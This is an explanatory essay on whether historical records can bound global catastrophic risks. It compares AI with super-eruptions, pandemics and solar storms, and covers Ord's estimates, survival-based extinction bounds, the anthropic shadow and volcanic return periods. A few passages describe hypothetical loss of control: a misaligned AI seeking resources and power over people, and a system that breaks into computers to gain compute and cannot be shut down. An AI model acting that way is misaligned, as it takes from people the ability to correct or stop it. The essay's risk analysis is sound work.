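# Whether historical data can bound AI risk: a comparison with pandemics, super-volcanoes and space weather

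## The claim that AI risk cannot be read from history

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious harm to people all over the world. A very large volcanic eruption, a pandemic or a nuclear war could cause one, and many researchers think artificial intelligence (AI) could too. People who estimate how likely such events are usually start from records of the past, such as the dates of old eruptions and the death tolls of old epidemics. Noy and Uher (2022) argued in *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* that this method fails for AI.

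Noy and Uher compared four risks: solar storms and other space weather, super-volcanic eruptions, pandemics with high mortality, and misaligned AI, which means AI whose goals do not match human values. They treated AI separately for two reasons. AI risk has no precedent, so unlike the other three it "cannot be reliably assessed using historical data and extrapolation". People may also be unable, in practice or even in principle, to predict how a system more intelligent than themselves will act. Noy and Uher therefore relied on hypothetical scenarios. They found no study that estimated the economic damage of an AI catastrophe, but they cited several estimates in the trillions of dollars for a severe solar storm.

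Noy and Uher are economists who surveyed existing research to persuade other economists to take these risks seriously. They published their paper in January 2022, ten months before the release of ChatGPT. They calculated no new probability for any of the four risks, but they ranked AI as most likely the largest. They based the ranking on opinion, including an informal poll at a 2008 conference in Oxford, where participants put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 5% from superintelligent AI, 2% from an engineered pandemic and 0.05% from a natural one. The ranking does not contradict the claim, because a risk can be both the largest and the hardest to measure, but it has weaker support than their frequencies for eruptions and storms.

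Human extinction has never happened from any cause, so "no precedent" must mean more than that the worst outcome has never happened. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) wrote in *Extinction of the human species* that extinction would take an event that has been very improbable historically or is entirely new. The natural hazards do have a series of smaller events from the same process. Tambora erupted in 1815 with an estimated magnitude of 6.9, Rinjani in 1257 with about 7, and Toba some 74,000 years ago with 8, the usual threshold for a super-eruption. Geologists can count eruptions at each size and extrapolate to sizes that they have rarely or never seen. Noy and Uher described no comparable series for AI.

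Noy and Uher's other reason is weaker than it looks. A poor chess player cannot predict a grandmaster's next move but can predict who will win. Noy and Uher made a similar prediction themselves when they adopted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that almost any misaligned system with general intelligence would seek resources and control over people, since both are useful for almost any goal. If that argument is sound, the broad direction of the system's behaviour is predictable even though its specific actions are not. They also put the contrast more mildly in their conclusion, where they described assessment as difficult for all four hazards and most difficult for AI.

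### Terms

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A global catastrophe can be much less severe. The Black Death killed perhaps 5–14% of the world's population in the fourteenth century, but Europe's population recovered after about two centuries.

The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate is constant at λ per year, the probability of at least one event in T years is 1 − e^(−λT), so a rate of 1% per year gives a probability of about 63% over a century. The *return period* is the average time between events of at least a given size, and it equals 1/λ when the rate is constant. Noy and Uher cite a return period of 17,000 years for super-eruptions, which implies a probability of about 0.6%, or 1 in 170, per century.

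This arithmetic requires a steady rate, and nobody has reason to assume one for AI. A 10% probability over the next hundred years does not imply 0.1% each year, because the danger depends on systems that developers may build early or late in the period.

*Stationarity* is the assumption that the process that produced the historical record still runs at the same rate. This is reasonable for super-eruptions, because human activity has not changed how magma collects underground. It fails for pandemics once laboratories can design viruses, because medieval plague records include no outbreaks of designed viruses.

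Even when a process is stationary, the damage it causes can change, because *vulnerability*, the harm that a given event does to the society it strikes, can change. The solar storm of 1859, known as the Carrington Event, was roughly three times as powerful as the storm of 1989, but it mostly disrupted the telegraph. The 1989 storm cut off electricity to more than six million people in Quebec for about nine hours.

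An *upper bound* is a value that the true rate or probability is unlikely to exceed, at a stated level of confidence. It is not an *estimate* of the true value. For instance, humanity's survival through about 2,000 centuries makes a natural extinction risk of 1% per century very unlikely, but is compatible with a true risk of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. When no good estimate exists, a bound can still be useful if it is low enough to rule something out, but a bound of 90% on AI risk would be too high to help much.

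For AI, the distinction between misuse and loss of control also matters. *Misuse* is deliberate harm that people do with the help of an AI system, such as when a terrorist group uses a chatbot to learn how to make and release a pathogen. *Loss of control* occurs when AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, a system might break into other computers to gain money and computing power for a goal of its own, and nobody can shut it down. Records of human violence may be somewhat relevant to the terrorist example, but it is harder to say what records would be relevant to a system that nobody can shut down.

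### Toby Ord's estimates

The most widely cited set of numbers comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who published *The Precipice* in 2020. In it he gave his probability that each of a range of hazards would cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Noy and Uher took several of their figures from him. The table has no row for solar storms. These are the rows that matter most here:

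| Hazard | Ord's estimate for the next century | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Super-volcanic eruption | about 1 in 10,000 | geological record, humanity's survival so far, some judgement |
| Natural pandemic | about 1 in 10,000 | humanity's survival so far, adjusted by judgement |
| Engineered pandemic | about 1 in 30 | judgement |
| Unaligned AI | about 1 in 10 | judgement and surveys |
| All causes, including others not shown | about 1 in 6 | dominated by the two rows above |

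In a podcast interview, Wiblin, Koehler and Harris's *#72* (2020), Ord called all the numbers his own subjective estimates and said he had deliberately kept them separate from the scientific figures in the rest of the book. But some rows have much more historical data behind them than others.

For super-volcanoes, Ord began with a chance of about 1 in 200, drawn from the geological record, that an eruption of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of molten rock will occur within the next century. Getting from 1 in 200 to 1 in 10,000 requires assuming that such an eruption would have about a 2% chance of destroying humanity's potential. No geologist has measured that 2%. Ord chose a low value because humanity has survived such eruptions before, so this step also relies partly on the past.

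The figure for natural pandemics involves more judgement. Ord again started from humanity's long survival, then asked whether modern conditions had changed the danger. Travel and closer contact between populations make a pandemic worse, while antibiotics, quarantine and an understanding of germs make it milder. He found it hard to say how these effects balance and left the figure at about the level of the other natural risks.

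He reached the AI figure of 10% by multiplying a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century by a 20% chance that, if they do, humanity loses control of its future. He based the first estimate on his own knowledge of the field and on surveys of AI experts and the public, both of which came out at around 50%. For the second, he cited the people who work on aligning AI with human values, who find the task extremely difficult and are not very hopeful. Neither estimate is based on how often something has happened in the past, and some researchers have argued that the result is too high, others that it is too low.

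Ord said that every estimate in his table could easily be three times higher or lower. MichaelA, in the online forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, found this margin surprisingly narrow and thought that even the order of magnitude might be in doubt. For AI, at least, Ord's own remarks support the criticism. In the interview he put the chance of losing control, once such a system exists, between 5% and 95%. Combined with his 50% for the first factor, that gives a range of 2.5% to about 48%, wider than a factor of three in either direction. He also said that 2% was not very different from his own 10%, and that in an area so uncertain it would not take much evidence to move someone by a factor of five.

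The rows also differ in what they count. Humanity's survival so far is much stronger evidence about extinction than about permanent collapse or oppression. In Ord's main AI scenario, people might well survive but have no say over their future, which he counts as an existential catastrophe. It is unclear whether the AI row also includes misuse. MichaelA listed five types of AI catastrophe, including systems that follow a malicious owner's instructions, and could not work out from the book which of them Ord's 1 in 10 estimate covers.

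In the interview, the philosopher Arden Koehler asked whether the least precedented risks had the highest estimates in the table because so little reassuring evidence exists about them. Ord agreed that the two were strongly connected. Someone who had thought an asteroid strike was a likely way for humanity to end would have to lower that probability after learning how long humanity has survived. No similar record exists to lower the initial estimate for AI, which comes from theory and judgement. Ord added that the lack of a record does not show that human-made risks are high, and that high estimates need separate arguments. Still, part of the thousandfold gap between the super-volcano and AI rows reflects a difference in evidence, though the size of that part is unknown.

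The total has the same problem, because AI and engineered pandemics together account for about 13 of the roughly 17 percentage points in "1 in 6". Super-volcanoes and natural pandemics together add 0.02 points. The total also depends on Ord's assumption that people will respond to the dangers as they become clearer. Had he assumed that people would mostly keep ignoring them, his estimate would have been about 1 in 3. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, which covers AI alongside super-volcanoes, severe pandemics and other risks, takes a more cautious approach and estimates likelihoods only where its researchers thought this feasible.

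### Two questions that people run together

One of Noy and Uher's reasons, the lack of precedent, is about the evidence on AI. The other, the difficulty of predicting a more intelligent system, is about the hazard itself, meaning what causes the harm and how it unfolds. Writers on the subject often confuse the two, assuming that a new kind of hazard must come with a new kind of evidence, or that poor evidence shows the hazard is of a new kind.

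Whether a risk is man-made does not determine how good the evidence about it is. Insurers price car crashes from past claims, even though crashes are entirely man-made. Super-eruptions are entirely natural, but nobody has ever watched one approach with modern instruments, so in that respect the evidence about them is very poor. When Wiblin and colleagues asked Ord why an eruption would be so hard to foresee, he answered that if large amounts of magma began to move under Yellowstone, experts would have little idea whether an eruption would follow, or whether it would come in one year or in seventy.

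Evidence about a hazard can also improve while the hazard stays the same. Ord said that the chance of an asteroid ten kilometres across hitting the Earth in an average century is about 1 in 1.5 million. Astronomers have searched for asteroids of that size near the Earth, found four, and calculated their paths, which lowered the estimated risk for the coming century to about a hundredth of the average. They did not need a longer record of impacts. Noy and Uher's sentence covers only historical data and extrapolation, so even if it is right, it leaves open whether some other method, such as a causal model or a direct test of AI systems, could improve estimates of AI risk.

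In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk reviewing his estimates, Ord distinguished two kinds of change behind the fall in climate risk. The risk had fallen partly because people had cut emissions below what he had feared, which reduced the hazard. Scientists had also narrowed the likely range of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5 °C to 2.5–4 °C, which changed only what people knew. He gave no new numbers and said that none of the old ones had changed much.

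On AI, he reported that the hazard itself had changed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were game-playing agents that learned to defeat an opponent, and the scenario behind his 1 in 10 was such an agent seizing control. By 2024 the leading systems were language models, which are not inherently agents, and he said the scenario no longer applied directly. He expected that people would be able to build powerful agents out of language models, as developers since have. Volcanic and solar hazards did not change comparably in those four years. A geologist can safely combine eruptions that happened thousands of years apart in a single record, but anyone compiling a record for AI has to ask whether systems from 2020 and 2024 belong in it together.

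## How human survival bounds natural extinction risk

The age of the human species is evidence about all natural causes of extinction at once. Ord used it in AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) to argue that the natural risk can hardly be as high as 1% per century. At that rate, the chance of surviving 2,000 centuries would be 0.99^2000, or about 2 in a billion. Ord (2015), in *Will we cause our own extinction?*, had already put the total natural risk below 1% per century, and probably below 0.1%.

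Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, turned this reasoning into a formal upper bound. They had no extinctions of *Homo sapiens* to count, so they used the length of time that humanity has survived. Survival time reflects the total risk from all natural hazards, because people who lived 100,000 years ago faced exploding stars and every other natural danger whether or not they knew about them. Estimating the chance that each hazard kills everybody and adding up the results might leave out hazards that nobody has discovered.

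### From survival time to a bound

The calculation assumes that the chance of extinction per year, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write as μ, is constant. The probability that a species lasts at least t years is then e^(−μt). A constant rate is a simplification, but it fits the fossil record of many groups of organisms fairly well.

Researchers know t roughly and want to estimate μ. For any candidate value of μ, they can calculate the probability that humanity would have survived this long, which statisticians call the likelihood of μ. A rate of 1 in 1,000 per year has a likelihood of e^(−200), which is practically zero, while a rate of 1 in 100 million per year has a likelihood of 99.8%.

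The last step is to choose a threshold L and reject every rate whose likelihood falls below it. The upper bound is the rate at which e^(−μt) = L, which is μ = −ln(L)/t, where ln is the natural logarithm. For t = 200,000 years and L = 0.1, −ln(L) is 2.30, so the bound is 0.0000115 per year, or about 1 in 87,000. For L = one in a million, −ln(L) is 13.8 and the bound is about 1 in 14,000 per year. Over a century, these bounds become about 1 in 870 (0.12%) and 1 in 145 (0.7%). The second bound is higher because it excludes only rates that would have given humanity less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting this long, so we can be much more confident in it.

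The probability that the true rate lies above the bound can differ from L, because it also depends on what someone believed before looking at the record. Someone who began by treating all rates as equally plausible would put this probability at exactly L, but someone with strong independent reasons to expect a high rate could still believe the rate is high.

Survival data also cannot set a lower bound on the risk, because the likelihood is highest when μ is zero. Getting a single estimate from a record without failures requires a rule of thumb, and the estimate depends on the rule. In *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2022) used 1/(3n) for n years without an extinction and got about 2 in a million per year, roughly a seventh of the bound at L = 0.1.

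The bound also depends on when the record starts. The 200,000-year figure comes from fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also considered earlier starting points.

| Start of the record | Years | Bound per year, L = 0.1 | Bound per century, L = 0.1 | Bound per century, L = one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 145 |
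| Fossils in Morocco with some older features | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 230 |
| Split from the Neanderthal lineage | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 2,550 | 1 in 430 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 1,450 |

A record ten times as long tightens the bound tenfold. The tightest bound at L = 0.1, 1 in 8,700 per century, is close to the 1 in 10,000 that AlterNet reported as Ord's estimate for all natural risks. But the genus is a weaker guide to our own species' risk than its long record suggests. Several species of *Homo* died out during those two million years, and the genus survived because at least one branch always remained, which is more likely than the survival of a particular species.

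If the rate has varied, the same arithmetic bounds its average over the whole period. But a single century with a 10% risk of extinction would have lowered humanity's chance of surviving all 200,000 years by only a tenth, so the record cannot rule out a few very dangerous centuries.

### The anthropic shadow

A species can only observe a past in which it survived. The resulting bias is called an *observation selection effect*. If every species that studies its past finds that it has always survived, its survival so far may be no evidence of safety.

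*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) illustrated the worry with a simple model. Suppose that a volcanic eruption as large as Toba has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and that humanity has a 10% chance of surviving one. Then there is a 50% chance of no eruption, a 5% chance of an eruption that humanity survives and a 45% chance of an eruption that kills everyone. People can look back on their history only in the first two cases, and in those they find an eruption about 9% of the time (5/55). The true probability is 5.5 times higher. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival falls towards zero, so the paper concluded that nobody should have confidence in historical estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. Extinction is such an event by definition, so if the paper is right, nobody should have confidence in a bound on extinction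 risk based on human survival.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to measure how large the bias could be. They added to their model the moment at which a species becomes able to collect data on its own survival and analyse them, which they called "observerhood". They then asked how probable a record of 200,000 years would be among species that reach this stage before dying out. The answer depends on how long the stage takes to arrive, and they tried four possibilities:

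- Observers appear through a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes language possible, with the same probability every year.
- Observers appear through a single event that becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows.
- Observers appear only after several chance events have happened in sequence.
- Observers appear after a fixed number of years, with no element of chance.

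With a single event at a constant rate, the bias is limited. Even if observers would normally take billions of years to appear, the likelihood changes only from e^(−μt) to (1 + μt)e^(−μt). This raises the bound at L = 0.1 from 1 in 87,000 per year to about 1 in 51,000, less than a factor of two, and the bound at L = one in a million from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

When the extinction rate is high, the species that produce observers nearly all do so early. Suppose that species typically die out after 1,000 years and that observers typically take a million years to appear. A few species will still produce observers, but nearly all of those observers will look back on a history of about 1,000 years. Observers with a 200,000-year history can therefore still rule out such a high rate.

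The fixed-time model removes this protection because it doesn't allow any species to produce observers early. If observers always take 195,000 years to appear, only the last 5,000 years of the record provide evidence about the extinction rate, and the bound at L = 0.1 weakens to about 1 in 2,200 per year. The models with a rising rate or several steps can fail similarly, but only with extreme settings. To make a 200,000-year record unsurprising at an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 per year, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had to give observers less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of appearing in the first 10,000 years.

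They considered such certainty about timing implausible. As evidence, they cited archaeological finds of art and advanced tools in parts of Africa from as early as 164,000 years ago, whereas such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. The finds are not direct evidence of when people could have developed the science needed to date fossils. They do show that one earlier stage arrived more than 100,000 years sooner in some places than in others, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed timetable.

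### Whether the shadow exists at all

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the bound needs no correction, because Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had left out part of the evidence. They took it as given that humanity had produced observers and asked only what its age adds. But the appearance of observers is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, especially if it takes a long time. The full evidence is that humanity has lasted t years and that observers appeared within that time. At extinction rate μ, the probability of this evidence is e^(−μt) multiplied by the chance that observers appear within t years in a species that survives. The second factor does not depend on μ, so it cancels when two rates are compared, and the original bound holds even in the fixed-time model.

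Thomas made the same point about the eruption model. Suppose that people look back over 20 periods and find that about one in eleven contained an eruption. They would expect to find this if the true chance were 50% per period, because eruptions with no survivors are missing from their past. But they would then have had only about 6 chances in a million of surviving all 20 periods, compared with about 18% if the true chance were one in eleven. Their survival is therefore evidence for a lower rate, which exactly cancels the upward correction they would otherwise make for the missing eruptions. They should estimate the rate from the eruptions they find, as they would estimate the bias of a coin from a series of tosses.

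The factor of 5.5 is therefore correct only as a measure of how much rarer eruptions will look to survivors if the true rate is already known to be 50%. The formula that Ćirković and colleagues gave for a series of disasters supports Thomas, because the chance of surviving each disaster is a separate factor in it and does not affect which disaster rate fits the record best.

A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, shows the practical stakes with a game of Russian roulette. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other fires once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. Players who plan to keep the same gun for a second round have about a 1 in 2 chance of surviving both rounds, while players who plan to switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance. The survivor therefore has a reason to keep the same gun, which would not be true if survival were uninformative.

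Thomas's argument relies on a view about how people should reason when they learn which observer they are. He holds that a human and a Martian who know the same facts about Earth should reach the same estimate, even though only the Martian could have seen humanity die out. He expected some philosophers to dispute part of his reasoning. The forum post describes one way to defend the anthropic shadow, which is to assume that there are very many inhabited planets and that observers should compare themselves only with those at the same point in their own planet's history. But it is unclear what "the same point" would mean on a planet with a different kind of life.

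The choice between these positions has little effect on the bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' single-step correction is less than a factor of two, and Thomas applies none. An older example from physics shows a difference of similar size. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) bounded the rate of cosmic events that would destroy the Earth and everything near it. To avoid the selection effect, they used the fact that the Earth formed late in the history of the universe, which would be surprising if such events were common. They concluded with 95% confidence that the average time between events is at least 2.5 billion years. Thomas calculated at least 4.5 billion years from survival alone.

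### Checks against other species

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also compared their bound with extinctions that had no effect on whether humans would be around to study them. The highest estimate they cited for mammals is a median of 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about a 1 in 560,000 chance each year that a typical species dies out. Other estimates for mammals and primates are several times lower. All of these rates are well below the bound of 1 in 87,000 from the 200,000-year record, but the highest is above the bound of 1 in 870,000 from the genus *Homo*, so the mammal data support the looser bound better than the tightest one.

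The fossil record of hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, also suggests that natural extinction risk is low. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median hominin species lasted about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the hazard rate is constant, those medians imply an annual extinction risk between about 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 1.4 million. Some of these species probably died out because of competition with *Homo sapiens*, so these estimates may include some extinctions that humans caused.

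Mass extinctions are much rarer. Five major ones have occurred in the past 541 million years, and a list that includes smaller ones has 18, or about one every 30 million years. Large eruptions are more frequent, but few of them would threaten a whole species. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also looked for signs that humanity had survived the Toba eruption only by luck. If it had, other large animals should show similar damage, but genetic studies found no sharp fall in population at that time in most great ape lineages. Eastern chimpanzees and Sumatran orangutans are possible exceptions.

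These comparisons make it unlikely that the bound is badly wrong for *Homo sapiens* as a species of large mammal, but they don't test how the modern world would cope with the same hazards.

### Extinction and collapse

Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, based his main objection on that gap. He agreed that most natural hazards have probably stayed about the same over human history, but argued that people have changed. A society that depends on electricity, trade and industrial farming may be vulnerable to events that scattered bands of foragers would barely have noticed. The clearest case is a solar storm strong enough to destroy power grids, which would have done almost no harm for most of the past 200,000 years. He also pointed out that *Homo sapiens* has lived through only one or two cycles of ice age and warm period, and that no civilisation has lived through any.

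He added that a collapse of civilisation could matter about as much as extinction, depending on whether the survivors recovered. Ord and Bostrom have argued that recovery would be likely in most cases, but Baum was less confident and left the question open.

The objection succeeds for collapse. The survival record shows only that some people always survived, which is compatible with disasters that killed half of humanity every few thousand years. Researchers who want a bound on collapse can count only the years since civilisation began, about 10,000 years ago. The same formula with t = 10,000 and L = 0.1 gives a bound of 2.3% per century, about 20 times weaker than the one for extinction. Even that is optimistic, because it assumes that the first farming villages and today's global economy face the same level of risk. The bound rules out almost nothing for an industrial society about 200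 years old, where it would be 68% per century.

The objection is much weaker for extinction. For it to hold, a natural event that foragers could have survived would now have to kill everyone, including people in remote places who grow or catch their own food. Baum's own example was a hypothetical future in which no subsistence farmers remain and subsistence farming is the only way to survive a collapse. That could happen, but it is not the case today. People are also more numerous and widespread than they were for most of the record, which makes some natural hazards less likely to kill everyone. Baum accepted that the risk may have fallen in some scenarios. He also agreed that humanity's long survival implies that natural hazards nobody could survive are very improbable.

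His stronger cases for extinction involve a natural event that sets off a human-made disaster. A small asteroid can explode in the atmosphere with the force of a nuclear weapon, and Baum documented seven incidents between 1990 and 2018 in which an impact prompted some kind of military reaction. If a government mistook such an explosion for an attack, it could start a nuclear war. No asteroid could have caused a nuclear war before 1945, so humanity's survival over the previous 200,000 years is not evidence that this risk is low.

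Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had anticipated this kind of case. They calculated that a natural disease could pose a 1 in 1,000 annual risk of extinction only if modern conditions had made it at least 14 times more dangerous, or 870 times on their tightest bound. Most of the risk would then come from modern conditions, so they would count it as largely human-made. Baum thought it might be better to abandon the distinction between natural and human-made risks. Despite this disagreement, neither side thinks the survival record can bound the risk that modern conditions add.

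### Risks that are newer than the record

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues state that their bound covers only risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. They concluded that human-made extinction risks are probably larger than natural ones, but said this judgement was far more speculative. Their main example was the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If a nuclear war had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing extinction, the risk that year would have been more than four times their loosest annual bound. Kennedy's odds and the one-in-a-thousand figure are both guesses, and the bound on natural risk doesn't make them more accurate.

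They also named artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks, among the technologies whose risks people should be slow to dismiss. Computers did not exist for almost all of the 200,000 years in their record, so human survival through those years is no evidence about how dangerous AI is. The same formula can be applied to AI only if t is measured from when the hazard began.

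## What the records of eruptions and solar storms show

Unlike human extinction, eruptions and solar storms have happened many times, and many left traces that scientists can date. Scientists can use those traces to estimate how often an event of a given size occurs, instead of only setting an upper bound on its frequency.

### From a list of events to a return period

Researchers date past events, estimate their sizes, and correct the list for events that left no surviving trace. They then fit a curve relating size to frequency, called a magnitude–frequency relationship, and read off the return period for the size that interests them. Small events are common enough to count, and the method assumes that larger ones become rarer in a regular way.

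An eruption's magnitude is the base-10 logarithm of the erupted mass in kilograms, minus 7, so an increase of one means ten times as much material. A super-eruption, at magnitude 8, throws out at least 10^15 kilograms. That is more than 450 cubic kilometres of magma, and such eruptions can cover whole continents with ash (Self, 2006).

In *The global magnitude-frequency relationship for large explosive volcanic eruptions*, Rougier, Sparks and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a database of 1,379 eruptions from the past 100,000 years. They assumed that eruptions around the world happen independently and at a constant average rate. If geologists know of n eruptions in a size range over Δ years, and have missed none, the best estimate of the rate is n/Δ. Adding up the rates for all sizes from m upwards gives λ(m), and the return period is 1/λ(m).

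The choice of curve matters more the further it is extended beyond the data. Rougier and colleagues estimated that an eruption of at least magnitude 5 happens every 14 years on average, one of at least magnitude 6 every 110 years, and one of at least magnitude 7 every 1,200 years. The return period grows by a factor of 7.9 from magnitude 5 to 6 and by 10.9 from 6 to 7. There are two equally reasonable ways to extend the series. The factor could stay at 10.9, which gives a straight line on a logarithmic graph, or it could keep growing by about 1.4 times at each step, as it did from 7.9 to 10.9, reaching about 15 and then 21.

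| Minimum magnitude | Return period if the factor stays at 10.9 | Return period if the factor keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1,200 years | 1,200 years |
| 8 | 13,000 years | 18,000 years |
| 9 | 140,000 years | 380,000 years |

The two answers differ by about 40% at magnitude 8 and by a factor of almost three at magnitude 9. Eruptions may also have a maximum size. Rougier and colleagues set this limit at magnitude 9.3, because the largest known explosive eruption, which produced the Fish Canyon Tuff about 28 million years ago, reached 9.2. With that limit, an eruption of magnitude 9.5 is impossible, whereas the straight line predicts one about every 470,000 years. The limit is a judgement, and one much older volcanic deposit has an estimated magnitude of 9.33, just above it. Changing the limit made no visible difference to their results below magnitude 8.5.

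The curve itself is a generalised Pareto distribution. If we ignore the maximum size, the share of eruptions above magnitude 4.5 that exceed it by at least x is (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ). Here σ sets how quickly eruptions become rarer with size, and ξ sets the shape of the tail. A ξ of zero gives the straight line, a negative ξ makes the largest eruptions rarer than the line predicts, and a positive ξ makes them more common. The best-fitting ξ was −0.026, with a 95% interval from −0.089 to 0.056, so the data are consistent with a tail that bends either way.

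The resulting return period for magnitude 8 was 17,000 years, with a 95% interval from 5,200 to 48,000 years. This interval corresponds to a probability of 0.2% to 1.9% per century. Both simple extrapolations in the table fall well inside it.

### Why the estimate for super-eruptions fell

Noy and Uher put the earlier estimate at one super-eruption every 100,000 to 200,000 years and attributed the new figure to a better correction for missing eruptions, but that correction explains only part of the change. The earlier estimate came from Mason and colleagues in 2004. Rougier and colleagues give its full range as 45,000 to 714,000 years, which barely overlaps with their own range.

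Mason and colleagues used 42 eruptions of at least magnitude 8 from the past 36 million years. Over so long a period, erosion and later deposits can remove or bury the evidence of an eruption, and nobody has a good estimate of how many have disappeared. The rate may also have changed, since the period includes two episodes of unusually intense volcanic activity. Rougier and colleagues used a shorter period and fitted one curve to all eruptions above magnitude 4.5, so their figure for magnitude 8 depends heavily on smaller eruptions, which Mason and colleagues left out.

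Missing eruptions are a serious problem even within the past 100,000 years. If the true rate is constant, a running total of eruptions should rise in a straight line. In the database it rises slowly, then steeply towards the present, as it would if geologists had failed to find many older eruptions. Rougier and colleagues therefore counted eruptions in each size range only from the date when the record seemed nearly complete, which they judged by eye. For eruptions below magnitude 7.5, this left mostly the past 2,000 years.

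They went back the full 100,000 years for larger eruptions because there are so few. The database contained four between magnitudes 7.5 and 8.5, but the trend from the other sizes suggested about three times as many. They concluded that several, perhaps eight, have not yet been identified, and treated the recorded number as a minimum. They also considered that geologists may have underestimated the volume of some large eruptions and so put them in too low a size range. For example, later work raised the estimated volume of the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini in Greece from 60 cubic kilometres to between 78 and 86, and its magnitude from 7.1 to 7.3.

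Rounding also affects estimates of how often large eruptions happen. Many recorded magnitudes are whole numbers, probably because volcanologists round to the nearest one. An eruption of magnitude 6.7 may enter the database as a 7, so anyone who counts eruptions from 7.0 upwards will count too many. Rougier and colleagues grouped eruptions from 6.5 to 7.5 instead. They suspected that this explains much of the gap between their return period of 1,200 years for magnitude 7 and the 420 years another group found using the same database. The record is relatively good for eruptions of this size, with at least three in the past two millennia, yet decisions about how to process it can change the estimated return period by a factor of almost three.

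The correction for missing eruptions assumes a constant eruption rate, but the recorded total could also steepen because eruptions have become more frequent. Wolff, Burke and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of large volcanic eruptions over the past 200 000 years*, tested this with an ice core from Dome C in Antarctica. Large eruptions send sulphur high into the atmosphere, and some of it falls on the ice sheet as sulphate. Snow buries each layer in order, so this record does not depend on deposits near the volcano surviving.

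Wolff and colleagues subtracted the background level of sulfate and counted the peaks that remained. To check how many might be noise, they also counted dips of the same size below the background, and found 28, compared with 678 peaks. The running total of peaks rose in almost a straight line for 200,000 years and didn't get steeper when the ice sheets melted at the end of the last two ice ages. This is good evidence that the rate of eruptions has been stationary for about as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed.

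The rates also agreed. Wolff and colleagues found 3.4 eruptions of at least magnitude 6.5 per thousand years, compared with 2.75 in the land record, and 0.78 of at least magnitude 7, compared with 0.8. But their conversion from sulfate to magnitude relies on a few eruptions of known size, and the amount of sulfate that reaches Antarctica also depends on the volcano's latitude and the sulfur content of its magma. They could not identify the magnitude 8 eruptions, so the ice core supports the lower part of the curve but does not test the super-eruption figure.

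That figure depends on whether large and small eruptions belong on the same curve. Rougier and colleagues argued that they do, because a worldwide total combines many different volcanoes, which tends to make the curve smooth. They accepted that using smaller eruptions in this way would be wrong if super-eruptions had a fundamentally different mechanism.

### From an eruption to extinction

Calculating extinction risk from a return period also requires an estimate of the chance that a super-eruption would kill everybody. Ord put the chance that one would cause an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, at about 2%. Toba is the best-studied case. Noy and Uher list it at magnitude 8, but the database that Rougier and colleagues used lists it at 9.1, which means more than twelve times as much material.

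Early research suggested that Toba caused prolonged global cooling of 3–5 °C, but later studies disputed both the size and the length of the cooling. In the ice core, the largest sulfate peak from the period of the eruption is only the sixteenth largest in 200,000 years, and less than half the size of the biggest. Wolff and colleagues therefore questioned whether Toba affected the climate more than any other eruption in that time, although they wanted data from other cores because deposits can vary a great deal between nearby sites.

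If Toba had only a modest effect on the climate, humanity's survival of it is weak evidence that people could survive a severe volcanic winter. But in that case, fifteen other eruptions would have left more sulfate in Antarctica than Toba did, and humanity survived all of them. Either way, people seem to have lived through several large shocks to the climate.

At its 10% threshold, the survival bound limits the risk of extinction from all natural causes to about 1 in 87,000 per year. If super-eruptions happen every 17,000 years and account for all of that risk, at most about one in five of them can be fatal to the species. Across the 95% interval for the return period, the limit on that share runs from 6% to 55%. With a return period of 100,000 years, there would be no limit, because humanity might have faced only one or two super-eruptions.

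A higher frequency of super-eruptions does not imply a higher risk of extinction, because the more of them humanity has survived, the less dangerous each one is likely to be. Ord's 2% is well below the 20% limit, so the record is consistent with it but doesn't establish it. The two-million-year record of the genus *Homo* would lower the limit to about 2%, but the ice core supports a steady eruption rate for only a tenth of that period.

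Rougier and colleagues concluded that volcanoes pose a larger risk to civilisation than people had thought. This is more convincing than the same claim about extinction would be, because humanity's survival so far is weak evidence about lesser harms. The closest evidence comes from smaller eruptions. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by about 1 °C, and crops failed on several continents. Famine and disease followed in Europe, the United States and China, although political turmoil also contributed.

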